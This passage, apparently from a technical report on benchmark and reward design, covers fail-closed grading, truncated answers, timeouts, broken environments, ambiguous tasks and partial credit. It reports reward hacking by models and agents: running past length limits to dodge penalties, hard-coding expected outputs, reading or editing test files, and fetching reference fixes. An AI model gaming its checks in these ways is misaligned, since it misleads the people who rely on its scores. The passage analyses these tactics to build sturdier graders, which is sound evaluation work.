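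The second grader can also restore credit for empty answers. Gupta and Joshi describe mathematics training with a language model as the only judge, in which five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Accepting more correct answers does not guarantee a useful reward either. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough (2026)* trained a model to program using another language model's verdicts. The trained model reached a peak score of 0.704 on the real tests with a small judge that recognised most correct programs but also passed too many wrong ones, compared with 0.871 with a larger judge. The experiment does not separate the effect of passing wrong programs from that of rejecting correct ones.

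If a second grader can give credit on its own judgement, a system trained against it can therefore learn to get credit for wrong answers again. A developer can reduce the risk by showing the second grader only the extracted answer, as TinyV does, and by leaving the score at zero when the second check fails or returns something unreadable. The developer should also run the null agent and the deliberately wrong submissions through both graders, and the harness should log each reversal as a use of a fallback. Huang and colleagues also found that checkers that give a direct judgement were harder to fool than those that write out their reasoning first.

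### Human review, more formats and appeals

An evaluator can have people review a random sample of rejected runs without creating a way around strict grading, as long as the evaluator uses the review only to estimate *b* and repair the grader. Suppose the strict grader passes 277 of 1,000 runs and reviewers find that three of 100 randomly chosen rejections were correct. The best estimate is that the grader wrongly rejected about 22 runs, which would raise the success rate to 29.9%. With only 100 runs reviewed, the rate could plausibly be between 28.4% and 33.8%. The evaluator should publish this estimate beside the original score and not rescore the three runs, because rescoring only those would make the result depend on which runs the reviewers happened to read.

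Reviewers should sample passing runs too, because an audit that looks only for false negatives can only raise the score. Reviewers also need enough evidence to judge the work. When Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots, one of the two language models found 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

Accepting more answer formats takes little work, and it is safe if the conversion cannot change the meaning. Removing a full stop after a number is safe, but removing every space is not, because it turns "1 2" into "12". Numerical tolerance often causes errors. The SymPy-based checker that Xin tested accepts a relative error of up to 0.01%, so it rejects 9,998 when the answer is 9,999 but accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. In every case where the correct answer was at least 10,000, it accepted an answer that was off by one. A developer who adds a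 format should therefore test wrong answers in that format as well as correct ones. *Before the Model Learns the Bug (2026)* recommends comparing permissive and strict versions of a checker in this way before training starts.

An appeal lets a system or its developer challenge a score of zero. To keep the evaluation fail-closed, they must supply evidence that a program or an independent reviewer can check, such as a derivation that turns the submitted expression into the reference answer. If the check does not finish, the score stays zero. A written argument to a language-model judge is not enough, because the system could learn to persuade the judge instead of doing the task. The harness should also limit the number of appeals and allow them only for the saved submission, so that an appeal does not become another attempt.

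If an appeal shows that the test is wrong, crediting only the system that appealed would be unfair to the others. In the `get_annotation` example, the evaluator should repair the test and regrade every system's saved submission, or void the task for all of them, as SV-COMP does with tasks that change after its deadline.

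## Timeouts, broken environments and ambiguous tasks

Strict grading rejects more correct work on hard tasks than on easy ones. Hard tasks take longer and use more memory, so their runs are more likely to hit a limit or crash. Their specifications also tend to leave more open, and their correct answers can take forms the grader's author did not expect, as happened with the mathematics checkers. A benchmark that scores all these cases as failures therefore underrates the abilities its hard tasks were meant to measure.

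Losing correct runs at different rates on easy and hard tasks can change a ranking. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are easy and half are hard, and the harness loses 1% of correct runs on the easy tasks and 25% on the hard ones. System A solves 80% of the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones, while system B solves 92% and 46%. A is better overall, at 70% against 69%, but the harness reports 62.1% for A and 62.8% for B.

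Giving the lost runs credit would bring back the toy grader's faults. But a harness can safely score a run less strictly if the system could not have caused the way it ended. A container failure before the task arrives meets this condition, but a timeout does not, because the system can cause one by being slow.

### Answers cut off at the limit

A training harness limits how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a language model's answer may contain. An answer that reaches the limit is truncated, usually before it states a result, so fail-closed scoring gives it zero. Some developers instead leave truncated answers out of the training update, because the model may have been reasoning well when it reached the limit.

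*DAPO*, a training recipe published in March 2025, argues for leaving truncated answers out of training. Its trainer originally penalised these answers, which adds noise to the reward because sound reasoning can lose points for its length alone. When the trainer ignored them, training became more stable and the results improved. The recipe also offers a compromise that adds a penalty for excessive length to the reward for correctness.

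Two months later, the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) came to the opposite conclusion. The Skywork team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with 16 answers per problem and a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and compared three rules for truncated answers. The table applies these rules to an invented group of four correct, six wrong and six truncated answers. Each signal is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, before the usual division by the standard deviation.

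| Rule for truncated answers | Group average | Signal if correct | Signal if wrong | Signal if truncated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score zero | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Count in the average, but train on finished answers only | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Leave out entirely | 0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 | 0 |

If the trainer excludes truncated answers, a model does better by being cut off than by answering wrongly. Apart from the rescaling, training then maximises accuracy on *finished* answers, P(correct)/P(finished). A model can raise this ratio by solving more problems or by running past the limit whenever it would have answered wrongly. Stalling raised the toy grader's average in the same way.

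In the experiment, accuracy on finished answers rose under this rule, but the share of truncated answers also rose steadily, and overall accuracy fell. The Skywork team writes that this "appears to be a form of reward hacking". Counting truncated answers only in the average gave intermediate results. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, which usually gives the model room to finish, all three rules led to the same accuracy, so leaving answers out had not produced a better model.

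This is fairly good evidence that training can exploit unpenalised truncation. However, if longer finished answers were more often correct, the model may have learned to write longer answers and hit the limit more often as a side effect. To distinguish these explanations, a developer would have to check whether truncation rises mainly on problems the model would otherwise get wrong. The Skywork figures are averages over all problems, so they don't show this.

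Other studies also found longer answers. In *VL Norm* (2025), leaving truncated answers out of training on a number puzzle didn't improve results and produced the longest answers of any method tested, probably because nothing penalised them. *DAPO*'s length penalty didn't improve results either, because it made answers so short that the model explored too little. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, answer lengths settled closer to the limit when the trainer left out more of the truncated answers. Performance rose quickly and then declined.

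Scoring truncated answers as zero also has a drawback. When the Skywork team began training one of its mathematics models, about 40% of the answers were truncated. Over the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose mostly because fewer answers were truncated, while accuracy on finished answers fell sharply. The model was at first learning to write shorter answers rather than to solve problems. Accuracy and answer length both increased once the team raised the length limit, so the early training did no lasting harm.

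Whether it helps to leave out truncated answers seems to depend partly on how many would have been correct. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) and *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) both found a benefit at a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which cuts off a lot of sound reasoning. At 32,000 tokens, the AceReason model did better when the trainer penalised truncation, especially on coding. *Tricks or Traps?* found little benefit at 20,000 tokens, where most of the truncated answers were unproductive. The Skywork result at 8,000 tokens doesn't fit this pattern, so the limit cannot be the only factor.

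A developer can measure how often a limit cuts off answers that would have been correct by letting a sample of truncated answers finish and grading them. If many are correct, the limit is too short. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that stalled because its limit was too short. A large share of its answers needed to be long, so excluding truncated answers discarded most of each batch and left too few for the trainer to compare. Raising the limit solved the problem.

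If raising the limit takes too much compute, the trainer can leave out only some truncated answers. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* got its most stable training and best final performance by ignoring a truncated answer only if it met certain conditions, such as not being incorrect and not repeating itself. This makes it harder for a model to avoid a penalty by repeating itself until it reaches the limit, although it could still learn to ramble without repetition.

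### Agents that run out of time

Agents can also run out of turns, time or room for the conversation history. *SWE-Master* (2026) tried leaving such runs out when training a coding agent, because an earlier project, DeepSWE, had reported that this made training more stable. But the agent's reward fell continuously until training collapsed. *SWE-Master* attributes the difference to the starting model and the training data, so the DeepSWE result may still hold for DeepSWE's own model and data.

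*Arctic-SWE* (2026) scores these endings by what they show about the attempt. A response cut off mid-generation gets −1, because it doesn't show whether the model can fix the bug and should be penalized more than a real attempt that fails. An agent that runs out of turns or context gets the ordinary grade, normally zero, because it made a real attempt and a further penalty would discourage exploration.

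The paper also warns against penalising length in general. If the penalty grows with the share of the budget used, an agent that quits after two turns gets almost no penalty and can score better than one that makes a genuine attempt and fails after a hundred.

Runs that hit a limit can decide the ranking in an evaluation. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models five scored runs on each of 100 programming tasks. If a run reached 1,000 steps or the maximum output length, they excluded it and ran the task again. They excluded 55 runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash for this reason, 27 by Claude Opus 5.5 and two by Grok 4.6.

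Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, and GPT-6 Astra, with no such exclusions, scored 63.7%. If 27 of Opus's 500 runs had scored zero instead of its average, it would have lost about 3.6 points, its entire lead. This estimate is rough, because the unfinished work might have earned partial credit if graded. The lead was also not statistically significant. But like other retries, these reruns can favour the system that triggers them. If the claim is that an agent can do a task within 1,000 steps, a run that needs more should count as a failure.

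A time limit can be wrong, and a benchmark author can test it on solutions known to be correct. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* for programming contest problems with many human solutions. They removed a correctness test if more than 20% of the correct solutions timed out on it. For speed tests they allowed up to 90% to time out, because these tests are meant to separate fast programs from slow ones.

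They also dropped any problem whose new tests rejected more than a quarter of the solutions previously considered correct. A much stricter cut-off would have removed hard problems where better tests were most useful. On one such problem, the new tests reduced the share of wrong programs that passed from 20.3% to 3.0%, while 80.5% of the solutions previously considered correct still passed.

### When the grader's machine fails

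Chambon and colleagues trained models to write programs that are fast as well as correct. They ran each program on a remote service that isolates it from other work. When the service returned no usable verdict, even after a retry, the harness could run the test on the training machine instead, but the two gave very different timings. With a 0.1-second limit, one model's programs passed 0.28% of the time on the remote service and 14.09% on the training machines. Timings also varied between repeated local runs of unchanged programs, whose speed ranking differed by 41 percentage points on average between the best and worst run.

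Using these local timings could reward a model for writing worse programs. Chambon and colleagues describe a program that passes a large test but uses too much memory, so the remote service records a slow time. After more training, the model writes a program that uses even more memory, and the remote service fails to return a time. The training machine then runs this second program successfully and reports a shorter time than the first program's. If the harness accepted that time, the second program would earn a higher reward despite using more memory.

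The harness therefore uses a local run only as evidence that a program gives the right output. If a test succeeds locally, the harness records a pass for a correctness test but a timeout, with the maximum time of 10 seconds, for a speed test.

Recording a timeout would be stricter in both cases, but on correctness tests it would penalize correct programs. A program has to pass every correctness test, so one false timeout changes its reward from positive to −1, the worst possible. If the remote service fails on each test independently with probability *f*, a correct program with *n* tests gets at least one false timeout with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With *f* = 0.1%, this is 13.9% for 150 tests but only 1% for ten, so the rule would do the most damage on problems with the most thorough tests.

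A false timeout on a speed test matters much less, because it does not make the program count as incorrect. A problem has about 120 speed tests on average, and the program's rank is averaged over them, so one false timeout worsens the average rank by at most about 0.8 percentage points.

Chambon and colleagues considered two other ways to handle such failures. At a failure rate of 2% and with 80 tests per problem, discarding every program with an unresolved test would lose about 80% of the data, and the remaining data would favour problems with few tests. Skipping only the unresolved test would lose less data, but a wrong program would pass if only that test could catch its bug.

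The chosen design is still fail-closed, because a program earns credit only after a check of its output is completed. Its weakness is that a program that exceeds the remote memory limit may still run on the training machine. A model could then learn to write programs that use too much memory, though they would still have to be correct.

These failures don't affect all models equally. The stronger of two models had more trouble with the remote service because it wrote more correct programs, which then went on to the demanding speed tests. Failures also came in bursts. In one training run, 0.77% of executions used the local backup on average, but the share briefly reached 41.6%, and the average reward fell from its usual 0.34 to 0.02 during that burst. At the worst recorded step, the service reported no hard errors, only a surge of inconclusive results. A developer who watched only the overall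 average or the error count could easily have missed the burst.

### Broken environments

A coding agent also depends on software that the harness installs before the agent starts, and a fault in that setup can make success impossible. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list six ways the reward became unreliable while they developed a system for training coding agents. They measured how often these problems occurred before adding defences against them.

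| Failure | Rate | Defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent reads the repository's history, which may contain the fix | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history while the agent works |
| Agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | Block network access from outside the agent's control |
| Agent edits the test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits |
| Grader applies the reference fix itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |
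| Grader needs network access | Not measured | Package everything the grader needs |
| Repository is only partly built | Not measured | Stop at the first build error and report a set-up failure, not a zero reward |

Scoring a set-up failure as zero penalises the agent for a problem it didn't cause. Suppose an agent solves a task in four of eight attempts, but two of the other attempts ran in a partly built repository where no fix could pass. If those two score zero, training discourages whatever the agent did in them, even if it wrote a correct fix. Reporting them as set-up failures instead avoids this.

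In training, Du and colleagues give no weight to runs that end in a set-up failure or exceed the time limit. These made up 2.4% to 7.1% of runs, depending on the agent software. Runs that reach a limit on turns or tokens are graded normally.

Excluding timeouts is riskier than excluding set-up failures, because an agent can start a command that never ends. With Claude Code, one of the three agent programs, timeouts were the most common reason for exclusion. Separate time limits for set-up, the agent's work and grading let evaluators exclude only delays that the agent could not have caused. Du and colleagues recommend such limits because set-up and grading are usually quick but occasionally take very long. Set-up took 22 seconds on average, but more than 275 in the slowest 1% of runs. Under a single overall limit, a slow start would leave the agent less time to work.

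Scoring broken runs as zero can also distort an evaluation. Du and colleagues scored them this way when they tested the models from four training experiments. All four experiments began from the same model, yet its initial scores differed by up to 2.4 percentage points. The difference shrank to 0.8 points when the researchers counted only the tasks that had run properly.

In another training run, the average score on the test tasks fell from 0.556 to 0.150, but set-up failures had kept 112 of the 172 runs from reaching the grader. If those runs were scored as zero, the other 60 averaged 0.43. A developer who saw only the overall average might have discarded a reasonably good model.

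### Tasks whose expected answer cannot be inferred

A task can be unfair even when the environment works, because the grader may accept only one of several correct answers. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports such cases among 154 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. One problem gives a number *N* and asks for two positive integers *A* and *M* such that *N* is the smallest positive exponent for which *A*^*N* − 1 is a multiple of *M*. For *N* = 1, any *A* works with *M* = 1, but the test accepts only *A* = 20250126, which nobody could infer from the problem.

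Nine problems were classed as ambiguous because the grader rejected some valid answers or a test contradicted the description. The agents could read and edit the test files. The table shows how many solutions were hard-coded, meaning the agent wrote expected outputs into its program or read them from the test file.

| Agent | Hard-coded, of 9 ambiguous problems | Hard-coded, of 145 other problems |
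| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0 |

Altogether, the agents hard-coded nine of 27 solutions to ambiguous problems and four of 435 solutions to the others. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the one-in-three rate for ambiguous problems is imprecise and may be too high. Gabor and colleagues identified two of the nine problems as ambiguous only while reviewing runs by hand, and they were more likely to notice a problem if an agent had cheated on it. The models also date from 2025.

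Even so, an ambiguous task rewards the wrong behaviour. All four of Codex's hard-coded solutions passed the tests it could see, whereas an agent that gave a different valid answer would have failed. An agent trained on such tasks would learn to look for the expected output whenever the description was ambiguous. Letting the agent decline helps less here than on an impossible task, because the agent may not know that the grader will reject its valid answer.

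The best remedy is to check the property the problem asks for instead of comparing the answer with one example. For the problem above, a short program can check that *A*^*N* − 1 is a multiple of *M*, and that this stops being true if *N* is divided by any of its prime factors. This grader accepts every valid pair within the stated size limits and no invalid one, so it is fairer without being easier to cheat.

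Many tasks have no such property to check. A request to build an attractive website, for example, has countless reasonable answers. *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026), a web programming benchmark, used a language model to expand vague requests into detailed design documents covering content, behaviour and appearance. This gives the grader something definite to check, but the benchmark no longer tests whether a model can work out what a user with a vague request wants. If the task's author can neither clarify it nor check all valid answers, removing it for every system is safer.

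### Partial credit, gates and caps

With pass-or-fail grading, an agent that completes nine tenths of a hard task gets the same zero as one that does nothing. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, four of the seven models earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so a pass-or-fail score would barely separate them. Vrdoljak and colleagues therefore split each task into weighted criteria, and the same four models scored between 32.2% and 40.0%.

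Two further rules limit partial credit. A gate is a condition that the work must meet to score above zero, for example that the agent left the repository's own tests untouched. A blocker is an essential criterion, and failing it caps the score below full credit, for example at 0.60. Failed blockers lowered the score of 7.8% of runs, and failed gates set 2.3% to zero.

Any condition that already holds before the agent starts should be a gate, not a weighted criterion. If "existing tests still pass" carried a tenth of the weight, a null agent would score 0.1 without changing the code. Vrdoljak and colleagues prevent this by requiring every weighted criterion to fail on the untouched repository.

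But partial credit still rewards stopping early. Suppose an agent is sure to score 0.60 if it omits an essential feature. If it tries to add the feature, it scores 1.0 with probability *p*, and otherwise breaks other parts and scores 0.3. Trying has the higher expected score only if *p* is above 3/7, or about 43%. Under pass-or-fail grading, any chance of success would make trying worthwhile. A lower cap reduces this threshold, but it also gives less credit to honest work that narrowly fails.

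Gates can also be wrong, and a run that fails a faulty gate loses its whole score. On a task in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* about cancelling queued jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five runs, while the much weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Vrdoljak and colleagues present this as a gate catching bad behaviour. They may well be right, but a gate that rejects the strongest model on every run is worth checking by hand.

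*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design to compare the software that lets a model act as an agent. Each of its 300 tasks has three to seven modules, and a module earns its weight only if all its checks pass. Tampering with protected files, disclosing sensitive data or taking a prohibited action reduces the whole score to zero.

On the general tasks, 50.8% of runs scored at least 0.8, but only 26.2% earned full credit. In one task that required applying a company policy, 64 of 70 runs got the main decisions right, but 21 of those 64 left out an exception they should have cited. An average score makes such work look nearly finished, although someone would still have to find and correct the omission. The top rank also depended on the score used, since OpenCode had the highest average and OpenClaw had the highest share of fully completed tasks. An evaluator who gives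 partial credit should also publish the share of fully completed tasks.

Partial credit is harder to protect from abuse when a program does not build. A grader can't test the buttons on a website that fails to start, but it could still give points in stages, for example 0.1 if the files are valid code and another 0.1 if the required pages exist. For newly generated websites, Lei and colleagues use an agent that tests the site in a real browser, whereas for edits and repairs a language model works through a checklist using the code changes and screenshots. If the site doesn't start, the grader can judge only the code, which can look convincing without working.

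Staged credit is safe only if a failed build can never score more than a working build with faults. Suppose a judge gives 0.4 to well-written code that does not build and 0.3 to a site that runs but has several broken features. An agent with the faulty site would gain 0.1 by breaking the build, because nobody could then test the features. Capping every failed build at the lowest score a running site can receive removes this incentive. If that lowest score is zero, failed builds must also score zero, and staged credit is impossible.
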